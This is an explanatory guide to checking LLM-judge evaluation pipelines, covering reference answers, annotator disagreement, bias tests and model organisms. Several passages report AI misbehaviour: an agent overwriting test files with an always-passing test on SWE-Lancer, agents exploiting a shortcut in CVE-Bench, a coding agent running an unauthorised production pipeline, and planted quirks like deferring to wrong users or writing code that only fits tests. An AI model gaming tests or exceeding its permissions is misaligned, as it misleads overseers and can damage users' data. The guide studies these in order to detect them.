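Many judge prompts include an expected answer, or reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that answer is wrong. They began with the 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 because of an arithmetic mistake, when the area is 3.

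Krumdick and colleagues corrected these answers and added 160 new business and finance questions with expert-written answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts checked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers left out the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no consensus or weren't sure. Five of the models then judged the responses using no reference answer, their own answer or the human-written one.

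These are GPT-4o's kappas when it had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| **Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly** | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| **Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly** | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers improved its judgments overall, but only because it had answered most of the questions correctly. When its answer was wrong, its judgments were hardly better than chance. The overall figure of 0.64 doesn't show this, and the problem would get worse on a harder benchmark.

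A good reference can matter more than a good judge. When grading single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human-written answers, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own. (GPT-4o still did better at comparing pairs, by 0.64 to 0.56.)

The researchers also tried other references on the questions GPT-4o could answer. The kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Teams can therefore save time by having people check a model's answers instead of writing new ones, but an unchecked answer may be worse than none. A judge that is shown its own answer is also more likely to favour its own responses.

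One weakness of the study is that the analysts saw the human-written answers while labelling. If one of those answers was wrong, the analysts and the judge could both have repeated the mistake, and their agreement would have looked like accuracy. The researchers had each new answer verified at least twice, so such cases were probably rare.

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, tested whether a judge can grade problems it can't solve. They gave judges "privileged information", such as a worked solution, that the models being graded didn't see. Their hardest test used 148 Olympiad-level maths problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions by other models. Seeing the worked solutions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with the experts by 0.37, to 0.71.

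A simple program that only checked the final answers reached 0.60. It had to record a tie whenever both answers were wrong, which was common on problems this hard, whereas a judge with the full solution could still identify the better attempt.

Zhou and colleagues also tested written guidelines on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses. The guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. But Gemini wrote many of the guidelines using 20 rated responses from each subset of the data, and the researchers then tested it on the whole subset, including those 20, so part of the gain may come from tuning on the test items.

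In a third test, on questions about images, privileged information made judges less biased towards long answers but had no effect on their preference for their own answers.

Even a correct reference answer may be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with lists of accepted ones. They wrongly passed 5 answers. They wrongly failed 66, mostly because the lists left out acceptable answers. The team can usually trust the verdict when an answer matches the reference, but may need to check a mismatch against other sources.

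Judges also sometimes ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead, even with prompts meant to prevent this. This might help when the reference is wrong, but it could also make a judge misgrade answers about a shop's refund policy, which the shop sets for itself. The shop could test its judge by changing "30 days" to "45 days" in the reference and checking whether the verdicts change.

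### What to do when informed people differ

Suppose ten experts grade a chatbot's reply, and six pass it and four fail it. Judge A passes the reply every time. Judge B passes it on 60% of runs and fails it on the other 40%. Which judge is better depends on what the team does with the experts' labels:

| Approach | Reference | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Force one label** | Pass | Always right | Right 60% of the time |
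| **Keep the spread of labels** | 60% pass, 40% fail | Off by 40 points | Exactly right |
| **Allow several correct labels** | Pass or fail | Always right | Always right |

Forcing one label makes sense when somebody has the authority to decide, such as a company enforcing its own policy. Keeping the spread of labels is better for predicting how a varied group of users will react. Allowing several labels suits criteria like "toxic" or "helpful", where one person may find more than one answer reasonable.

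*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues for the last approach. Suppose 60 of 100 people say a comment isn't toxic and 40 say it is. The two groups may firmly disagree, or all 100 people may think either answer is reasonable and have picked one because they had to. The votes are the same in both cases, so no statistical method can distinguish the cases using the votes alone.

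Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every answer they consider reasonable. The team can then compare how often people and the judge include each answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the paper's final version, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by the paper's method. On toxicity, forced labels ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first out of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best. A team that already has forced labels doesn't need to start again, because collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item.

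However, what counted as "really the best" depended on an assumption. The judges marked every answer they considered reasonable, but the human data contained only forced labels, so the researchers simulated the missing human responses. They did this by assuming various rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments show that forced labels can seriously mislead a team, but not how often this happens.

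### When can a judge replace a person?

If people disagree, no individual will match the majority every time, so it is unfair to expect that of an LLM judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with each person in turn. The test needs at least three people, who should label 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ana and Ben pass a reply, Carla fails it, and the judge passes it. The test first leaves out Carla and compares how well she and the judge agree with Ana and Ben. The judge matches both and Carla matches neither, so the judge wins. Then the test leaves out Ana. She and the judge each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

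After doing this for every item, the test checks whether the judge does at least as well as each person, with a small allowance because judges are cheaper. If the judge passes against at least half of the people, the team can use it instead of hiring another annotator. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten data sets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt.

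The original test works best when the same few people label everything, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version without this requirement. The new test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance.

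Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, 95 passed (47%), though some of those probably passed by luck. The outcome depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test, but they advise against using it when people hardly agree, because there is then little common judgment for a model to match.

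Both tests measure whether a judge agrees with a group of people, so neither can detect a mistake that the whole group makes, such as believing that the tongue has a separate zone for each taste.

A simpler comparison can make a judge look better than people when it isn't. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how strongly chatbot responses endorsed what users had said, and their kappa was only 0.40. The LLM judges' kappas with the experts' average ratings were at least 0.63. But averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to agree with than either expert. Calderon and colleagues' test avoids this problem by measuring both the judge and the person it might replace against the same remaining annotators.

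### Labels made by models

Some researchers avoid much of the cost of human labelling by creating the faults themselves. For Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), an LLM edited records of real sessions with AI coding agents and inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or deletions the user hadn't authorised. The data set has 2,904 sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures from 1 to 10.

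Apollo's researchers knew which failure each session contained, but not exactly how severe it was, because the editing model could make a failure more or less severe than intended. To measure severity, they had several models score each session, then review and correct the scores. Unlike the 16 judges, these models were told what the inserted failure was. The researchers revised this process until they agreed with its scores in 99 out of 100 cases.

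One mismatch in 100 new, randomly chosen sessions would show that the process was right at least 95% of the time. But if the researchers used the same sessions while revising the process, those sessions were tuning data and the true figure could be lower. A blind check would also be stronger evidence.

Apollo Research itself warns that the comparison is circular, because a judge does well by agreeing with other models, whether or not they are right. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores but 0.93 with another judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which is higher than any judge's correlation with the reference.

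One possible explanation is that the two Claude models make the same mistakes. If the reference scores were exactly right and the judges' errors were unrelated, two judges that each correlated with the reference at 0.90 would correlate with each other at only about 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

The other possibility is that the reference scores are less accurate than the judges. Suppose each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the true severity, the reference scores had a correlation of 0.933 with it, and all their errors were unrelated. The judges would then have a correlation of 0.965 × 0.965 ≈ 0.93 with each other and 0.965 × 0.933 ≈ 0.90 with the reference scores, as Apollo found.

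Judges from the same company often differed from the reference on the same sessions and in the same direction, with correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The judges' shared mistakes probably explain at least part of this, because errors in the reference would affect every company's models, and Apollo found no similar pattern among the Gemini models. Apollo recommends averaging judges from different companies. The best group of three had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference, though Apollo picked that group using the same data.

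Some of the disagreements look like the one among the Thai examiners. In one session, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline, which changed real data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, and the researchers thought 7 or 8 was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 because the fix was correct and nothing had gone wrong, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7 because the agent had no permission to run the pipeline. A rule on whether to score actual or potential harm would probably bring the judges' scores closer together.

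Inserting a fault doesn't guarantee a correct label either. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Land and Bikel audited, sometimes pairs a very short correct answer with a detailed one containing an inserted flaw. The flaw can be so minor that the detailed answer is still better. Real coding sessions may also contain failures that nobody inserted.

Labels made by models are still useful for comparing many judges cheaply or for building a large stress set. A team can check how far to trust them by having people score a random sample of about 100 items without seeing the models' scores. The team should also use a judge from a different model family than the models that write the labels.

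## What should a new pipeline check before its first results are believed?

A team should first run the quickest checks, which need no human labels and catch faults that would spoil the other checks. These cover everything in the pipeline except the quality of the judge's decisions. The team should then test the judge for biases before reading the results.

### Right answers and wrong answers

A known correct answer should get full marks. The team checks this by sending the expected answers through the whole pipeline as if the target model had written them. For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, the equivalent is a script that performs each task correctly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call this an "oracle solver" and recommend writing one.

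If a correct answer loses marks, the expected answer may be wrong, the task may be impossible, or the grading code may require a format that the target model's prompt didn't specify. Zhu and colleagues mention a set of maths problems whose grading code assumes that answers begin with "Answer:". They also cite an earlier finding that hidden assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%.

Correct solutions can stop working over time. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, relied on real websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke when those websites changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. A team whose tasks depend on anything outside its control should rerun the correct solutions before every evaluation.

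Next, the team submits answers that should fail, starting with an empty one and then, as a more demanding test, one with the right format but invented content. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tried both on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data source. An empty file with a tidy log and description scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. The grading program checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent reported, but never compared them with the true records.

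The benchmark's published scores had been a warning sign, because two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100 and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Part of the reason was that the software connecting the models to their tools did most of the work, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. Comparing the records with the true ones wasn't enough to separate the models, because the models still made almost none of the important decisions. When the researchers also made the models do the software's work themselves, the scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models.

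Some tasks also need a random baseline, because an agent that acts senselessly may score better than one that does nothing. *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early run, random key presses passed four of the checks too easily, so the researchers tightened two, replaced one and dropped the other.

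### The agent that did nothing

The best-known failure of this kind involves τ-bench, a benchmark from the software company Sierra. An agent acts as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop, talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. Some customers ask for something that policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grading code checks that the database hasn't changed.

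Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent had passed 35% of the airline tasks. A few other tasks only required certain text to appear in the agent's replies, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for the original 50 airline tasks, lists 13 agents with accuracies from 21% to 59%. Four of them scored below 38%, which is what the agent that did nothing scored. Princeton HAL also warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, and offers a version with only the other 26.

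It isn't clear that anyone has fully fixed the problem. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later release, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks after outside audits, but the announcement doesn't mention agents that do nothing. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks with the scoring rule of the second version, τ²-bench. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer every required fact. A judge also assesses whether the agent followed company policy, but its verdict doesn't affect the score. Under this rule, a silent agent still passes any task that requires no change and no facts. Counting how many such tasks remain would require running the silent agent again.

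Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for UK AISI's evaluation software, adds plain-language goals that a grading model checks. This could stop an agent that says nothing from passing if the goal is to explain that a ticket is non-refundable. The same agent would pass if the goal is only to avoid changing the ticket.

The team testing whether its assistant abandons correct answers uses a criterion with the same weakness. It counts a conversation as "not abandoned" whenever the assistant doesn't give up a correct answer, so an assistant that never replies to the user's objection gets a perfect score. The team can fix this by counting empty final replies separately.

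If a benchmark can't avoid giving some credit for nothing, its scores should at least show how much. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales each score between a floor, which is the score for uninformative answers, and a ceiling, which is the score the correct labels get when graded against themselves:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 38% and a ceiling of 100%, an agent that scores 58% has a rescaled score of 20/62, or about 32%. Repairing the tasks is still better, because rescaling can't show whether an agent refused a request for the right reason.

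### Missing verdicts and missing outputs

The pipeline should count unreadable verdicts, refusals by the judge and cut-off transcripts separately from fails. The team can test this by temporarily replacing the judge with a short script that returns gibberish and then a refusal, and by sending in a transcript that stops mid-sentence. Each should appear under its own heading in the results, and all the counts should add up to the number of items.

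Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs and passes 752, fails 188 and gives no readable verdict on 60. The score is 80% if the team leaves out the 60, 75.2% if the software counts them as fails and 81.2% if it counts them as passes. Leaving them out is usually best, but only if they resemble the graded outputs. A judge is most likely to refuse to grade harmful outputs, which are the ones a safety evaluation is meant to count. If more than one or two percent of verdicts are missing, somebody should read the outputs without verdicts.

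A missing output from the target model needs different treatment. If the model had a fair chance to answer and didn't, leaving the item out would reward the model for skipping hard tasks. *Agent in a Bottle* has agents label a large set of items within a budget and replaces each missing label with an uninformative one, so an agent that delivers nothing gets the same score as one that guesses blindly.

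Sometimes neither model causes the failure. Zhu and colleagues describe agents that failed tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, because the sites limited how many requests the agents could make. They recommend that a pipeline detect interruptions in outside services and stop the evaluation.

### Setting thresholds before looking

Unlike the checks on the machinery, the checks on the judge have no obvious pass marks. A team that already knows its new assistant did well may find reasons to accept a judge that changed 15% of its verdicts when somebody reworded the rubric. Before running these checks, the team should therefore write down what results it will accept, how many items it will use, and what it will do if the judge fails.

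The thresholds depend on what the team wants to find out. A team trying to detect a 5-point improvement can tolerate a bias that moves scores by one point, but not one that moves them by four. A four-point bias may not matter if the team only wants to tell a terrible model from an excellent one.

Registering a prediction in advance doesn't help if the grader measures the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction about ComtradeBench before running a stress test, and the benchmark's original grading program confirmed it. The predicted effect disappeared when they compared the same runs with the true records.

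### Changing things that shouldn't matter

In three tests of the judge, the team has the judge grade some items, changes something that shouldn't affect the grades, and has it grade them again. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses this design to test for many kinds of bias and reports the share of verdicts that stay the same.

Verdicts can also change by chance, so the team should grade the unaltered items twice to see how often that happens. It should mostly use borderline items from its golden set, because small biases seldom change the verdicts on a truth set.

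**Order.** If the judge compares pairs of answers, the team shows it each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge chooses the same answer both times in 38 of 50 pairs. In the other 12, it chooses a different answer when the order is swapped, which means it chose the same position twice. If that was the first position in six pairs and the second in the other six, the answers were probably about equally good. If it was the first position in all 12, the judge favours whatever comes first, since a judge with no position bias would produce a split that extreme only about once in 2,000 tests. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

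To test whether the judge favors longer answers, the team adds a paragraph to each of 50 answers that repeats what the answer already says. Somebody should check that the paragraph adds nothing new. The grades should stay the same, or fall slightly if the rubric rewards brevity. If they rise, a target model could improve its score just by writing more. The team can tell the judge to ignore length, but it should then repeat the test to see whether the instruction worked.

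To test whether the rubric's wording affects the results, two people each rewrite it without changing its meaning, and the judge grades the same 100 outputs with all three versions. The team compares the individual verdicts as well as the overall score, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If most of the changes involve a few outputs, the rubric is probably ambiguous about them, and the team needs a rule to cover them. If the changes are spread across many outputs and the overall score moves, the judge is reacting to the wording itself. The team should then choose the version whose verdicts best match human labels, not the one that gives its own model the highest score.

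It is harder to check whether a judge favours models from its own family, because those models may really be better. The team needs human grades for outputs from at least two families. Suppose people give assistant A an average of 7 out of 10 and assistant B an average of 6, while a judge from A's family gives them 6.5 and 4.5. The judge scores A 0.5 points lower than people do and B 1.5 points lower, so it favours A by one point and doubles the gap between the assistants.

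A team without human grades can use a second judge from another family. If the two judges disagree about how much better A is, at least one of them is biased, but the comparison can't show which.

### Estimating biases and results together

Running a separate experiment for every possible bias takes time, and the biases can overlap. A judge may seem to favour its own model family only because that family writes longer answers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, proposes using a regression, a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors on one outcome, to estimate the biases and the main result at the same time. A version of the paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

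The paper follows a fictional researcher called Florence, using simulated data. She wants to know which of two models, A and B, is better at answering open-ended questions. Each model answers 50 questions, and both Florence and a judge grade all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The regression gives every grade an underlying score:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B, so the gap between the judge and Florence is 2β₁ and the gap between the models is 2β₂. Cutpoints divide the underlying scale into the ten grades. The method estimates them from the data, so it doesn't have to assume that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

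For Florence's data, β₁ is negative, so the judge is harsher than Florence, and β₂ is positive, so model A is better than model B. Both 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent of confidence intervals) exclude zero. Florence can choose model A without fixing the judge first, because the judge's harshness affects both models equally and cancels out in the comparison.

To look for favouritism, Florence adds a second judge. One judge comes from model A's family and the other from B's. She also adds a term for each combination of grader and model:

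φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model)

β₁ accounts for a judge being equally harsh to every model, and β₃ captures any special treatment of one model. In the simulated data, each judge seems to favour the model from its own family, but some credible intervals overlap, so Dubois and colleagues say Florence would need more data to be sure.

An effect can be real but too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range around zero that counts as negligible, and they mention −0.18 to 0.18 log-odds as a common choice for models like this one. If Florence gives half of the answers a 7 or higher, a judge that is 0.18 log-odds more generous would do so for about 54.5% of them. The two graders count as practically equivalent only if the whole credible interval for their difference is inside the range. An interval from −0.5 to 0.6 includes zero, but there isn't enough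 data to conclude that the judge is unbiased.

The regression can also explain poor agreement. In another of the simulations, a standard measure of agreement between the graders is below zero, which is worse than chance. The regression shows that the people consistently give higher grades than the judge, but no grader treats particular questions very differently from the others. When Florence removes the constant differences between graders and recalculates the agreement, it rises substantially. She can therefore keep the judge and use a different pass mark or a small correction, though she would need to replace a judge that disagreed at random.

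Florence checks for length bias similarly. For comparisons between pairs of answers, she adds the difference in length as another factor, with a separate effect for each grader. Suppose the judge's effect is 0.2 for every 100 extra tokens (pieces of words). Between two otherwise equal answers, it would choose the one that was 200 tokens longer about 60% of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the judge's effect alone doesn't prove a bias. If Florence's effect is close to zero and the judge's isn't, the judge is probably rewarding length for its own sake.

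Because the data are simulated, these examples show how to use the method but not how large the biases of real judges are. The regression finds only the biases someone thought to include. It can't replace reading the outputs, and it still needs human grades for some of them.

### Reading the first results

Once the judge has passed its tests, the team can look at the target model's results, starting with individual transcripts instead of the average. The team should draw perhaps 30 passes and 30 fails at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

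*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures into four useful categories: the agent really failed, the grader made a mistake, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell. Only failures in the first category give the team information about the agent. Two LLM judges reviewed the complete runs, and two groups of people labelled them independently, without seeing the judges' conclusions.

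The study included no passing runs, so it couldn't detect any that had passed by mistake. Teams often leave out passes too, because people tend to investigate disappointing results first. But some of the worst faults produce passes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the test files with a test that always succeeds. Someone reading a few of those passing runs would notice immediately.

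The team should also list the pass rate for each task and look for clusters at the top or bottom. If every model passes a task, the task may contain a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting the server themselves. After the researchers closed this route, success rates fell by 10%.

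A task that every model fails may be broken. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In a longer version of the study, the pass rate after repair rose from 0% to 23% on a task that involved installing Windows 3.11, and from 5% to 80% on a programming task. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came from tasks where outside software had changed, the computing resources were wrong or the instructions were faulty. After the repairs, each task could be solved by at least one agent.

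A pass rate of zero can mean that a task is broken or just very hard, and the quickest way to find out which is to run a script that performs the task correctly. A broken task can also have an ordinary pass rate. In one Terminal-Bench task, a fault had left the grading program without the correct answer, so it accepted outputs that it should have rejected. The pass rate was 53%, and it fell to 37% after the repair. A list of pass rates wouldn't have revealed this fault, but submitting a deliberately wrong answer might have.

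The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). The faulty version was therefore almost as useful for finding the best agent, but it was badly misleading about how many tasks an agent could do.

### A pipeline that passes its truth set

Suppose the team with the 40 conversations has run its pipeline on 1,000 conversations with each of two assistants. The old assistant abandoned a correct answer in 14% of them, and the new one in only 6%. The judge grades one conversation at a time and comes from a different company than the assistants, so the team skips the tests for order and for favouring its own family. These are the results of the other checks:

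| Check | Threshold set in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted assistant that always keeps its correct answer** | None of 40 flagged | None flagged | Pass |
| **Scripted assistant that always gives in** | All 40 flagged | All flagged | Pass |
| **Assistant that never replies** | All 40 counted as "no reply" | All counted | Pass |
| **Unreadable verdicts, refusals and unfinished replies** | At most 10 of 1,000 | 4 | Pass |
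| **Truth set** | At least 39 of 40 right | 40 right | Pass |
| **Reworded criterion** | Reported rate moves by at most 2 points | 1 point | Pass |
| **Padding before the final answer** | At most 2 of 60 verdicts change | 19 change | **Fail** |
| **Reading 30 flagged and 30 unflagged conversations with the new assistant** | At most 1 wrong verdict in each group | None wrong among the flagged, 3 among the unflagged | **Fail** |

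For the padding test, the team took 30 conversations in which the assistant abandoned its answer and 30 in which it didn't, and added a long, neutral summary of the discussion just before the assistant's final answer. Nineteen verdicts changed, all from "abandoned" to "not abandoned". The three mistakes among the unflagged conversations were also abandoned answers judged "not abandoned", and in all three the assistant gives in at the very end of a long reply.

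The judge may be too lenient towards long replies, or it may not be receiving the end of them. To find out, the team moves the padding to after the final answer. The conversations are just as long as before, but the judge now flags all 30 cases, so it isn't simply favouring length. The team also notices that the 19 changed verdicts belong to the 19 longest conversations. It then prints the exact text the judge received and finds that every long conversation is cut off after 3,000 characters, a limit somebody had set months earlier to save money.

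The truth set couldn't reveal the fault because its longest conversation has only 1,800 characters. Counting unfinished replies didn't reveal it either, because the assistant had finished its replies before the team's code shortened them.

The three mistakes also allow a rough estimate of the new assistant's true rate. If the judge missed 3 of 30 unflagged conversations, it probably missed about 94 of all 940, which would put the rate near 15% instead of 6%. An estimate from only 30 conversations is very uncertain, so the team removes the limit and reruns the judge on both assistants. The old assistant, which writes short replies, stays at 14%. The new one rises to 15%, so its apparent improvement came entirely from writing longer replies. Before the next evaluation, the team adds several long conversations to its truth set, including some in which the assistant gives in only in the last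 sentence.

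## Can the evaluation tell apart models that are known to behave differently?

Suppose the simulated user in the team's evaluation objects once, politely, and then accepts whatever the assistant says. An assistant that gives in only when a user insists three times would keep all its correct answers, and a perfect judge would report that it gave in 0% of the time. But real users who insist would still get wrong answers. Testing the scripted assistant that always gives in can't reveal this problem, because that assistant gives in to any objection.

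To test the scenarios and the judge together, the team runs the whole evaluation on a model known to show the behaviour and on an ordinary one, and expects clearly different scores. A model organism, named after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, is a model that somebody has deliberately made to show a behaviour. The easiest way to make one is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins.

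*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a simple test of this kind for a multiple-choice benchmark of misaligned behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when its system prompt told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt told it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. A strong model, at least, can therefore tell which answers the benchmark counts as misaligned. But the second prompt asked for those answers outright, so the test doesn't show that the questions would elicit them from a model without such a prompt. The researchers also tested models trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour, which tends to make models misbehave more widely, and these models also scored substantially higher for misalignment.

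### Ten quirks in Bloom

Gupta and colleagues ran a more demanding test of Bloom, the Anthropic tool whose judge they had compared with people on 40 transcripts. They wrote system prompts to induce ten quirks, one prompt per quirk. For each quirk, they compared Claude Sonnet 4 with the prompt (the model organism) to the same model without it (the baseline). They used Sonnet 3.7 for any quirk Sonnet 4 was already known to have.

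For each quirk, Bloom produced 50 rollouts (complete test conversations) with the organism and 50 with the baseline, and the researchers repeated this three times. They hid the quirk's instructions from the judge and from the model that played the user, because otherwise the judge could have recognised the organism from its prompt rather than its behaviour.

Bloom clearly separated the organism from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks. Giving it example transcripts of the quirk made little difference. Anthropic published the share of rollouts that scored at least 7 out of 10, including these:

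| Quirk | Baseline | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending inanimate objects as if they had moral worth** | Near 0% | 68% to 72% |
| **Deferring to users who are wrong** | About 0% | 43% to 45% |
| **Writing code that only fits the tests** | About 39% | 86% to 87% |
| **Self-promotion (with example transcripts)** | About 65% | About 57% |

Self-promotion was the exception. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. The eight-point difference in the wrong direction is small enough to be chance. The evaluation had measured both models properly, and the mistake was assuming that the baseline didn't have the quirk. A team that counted every baseline rollout as a true negative would have calculated a specificity of about 35% and perhaps replaced a good judge.

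The result does not show whether Bloom can detect a difference in self-promotion, because the two models did not differ in it. The researchers could test this by adding a third model with a system prompt that tells it to be modest.

The test was also easier than a real evaluation because the researchers used the same description of each quirk to make the organism and to tell Bloom what to look for. If a description of deference mentions only factual questions, the organism will defer on factual questions and Bloom will ask about them, so Bloom will pass the test even if it would miss a model that defers on moral questions. A team can make its test harder by having somebody who hasn't seen the evaluation write the organism's instructions.

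Another Bloom experiment shows why testing the judge isn't enough. For three of the quirks, the researchers kept the scenarios and the judge the same and changed only the model that acted out the scenarios with the target. In one quirk, "increasing pep", a model gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. With most of the models acting out the scenarios, the organism scored about six points higher than the baseline on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5, it scored only about one point higher, because GPT-5 barely brought the quirk out. Testing the judge on a truth set of finished transcripts couldn't have revealed this, since the judge was the same throughout.

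Scenarios that work on one target model may not work on another. Anthropic warns about this for scenarios that researchers found by searching for interesting failures. These scenarios often contain details that suit the models used in the search, so a lower failure rate in a different model may only mean that nobody has found the version that works on it.

### Planting faults of different strengths

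Most of the quirks in the table appear in a large share of the organism's conversations, so an evaluation could detect them and still miss a rarer fault. A team can check for this by planting the same fault at several strengths and recording how often the evaluation detects it at each strength. Plotting the probability of detection against strength gives a detection curve.

The simplest measure of strength is how often the fault appears. Suppose an assistant abandons a correct answer in 5% of the evaluation's conversations, the judge is perfect, and the team runs 50 conversations. The chance that none of them contains the fault is

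0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

so the evaluation will miss the fault completely about 8% of the time.

Real judges make this worse. Suppose the judge catches 90% of abandoned answers and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. A single flag now means little, because a faultless assistant would get at least one in 64% of evaluations. The team therefore decides that it needs four flags out of 50, which a faultless assistant would get only about 2% of the time. With 200 conversations, it needs eight. These are the chances of detecting the fault:

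| Share of conversations with the fault | Perfect judge, 50 conversations | Imperfect judge, 50 conversations | Imperfect judge, 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| **2%** | 64% | 12% | 48% |
| **5%** | 92% | 40% | 95% |
| **10%** | 99% | 80% | Over 99% |
| **20%** | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |

The detection threshold is the lowest rate of misbehaviour that the evaluation reliably finds. If "reliably" means at least 80% of the time, the threshold is about 3% with the perfect judge. With the imperfect judge, it is about 10% for 50 conversations and about 3.5% for 200. A team that reports "no sign of the behaviour" should also report this threshold, because it could get the same result from an assistant that misbehaves in 5% of conversations.

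The team can calculate this table without building any model organisms. But the calculation depends on two assumptions, that the scenarios provoke the fault as often as real use does and that the judge still recognises milder forms of it, and the team needs model organisms to test them. It could use system prompts to make one assistant that gives in to any objection, one that gives in only to people who say they are experts, and one that only starts to hedge.

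For trained models, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe something close to a dial. They take a model before and after the training that planted the fault and average the two sets of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 0 the model is the original, and at q = 1 it has the full fault, but the fault's frequency doesn't rise in proportion to q. One of the models recommended aggressive treatment when a patient was young. Its rate of biased answers was about the same at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below the required level only at q = 0.6 or lower. A team that uses this method should measure how often the fault appears at each setting and plot the curve against that frequency.

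### When the curve stays flat

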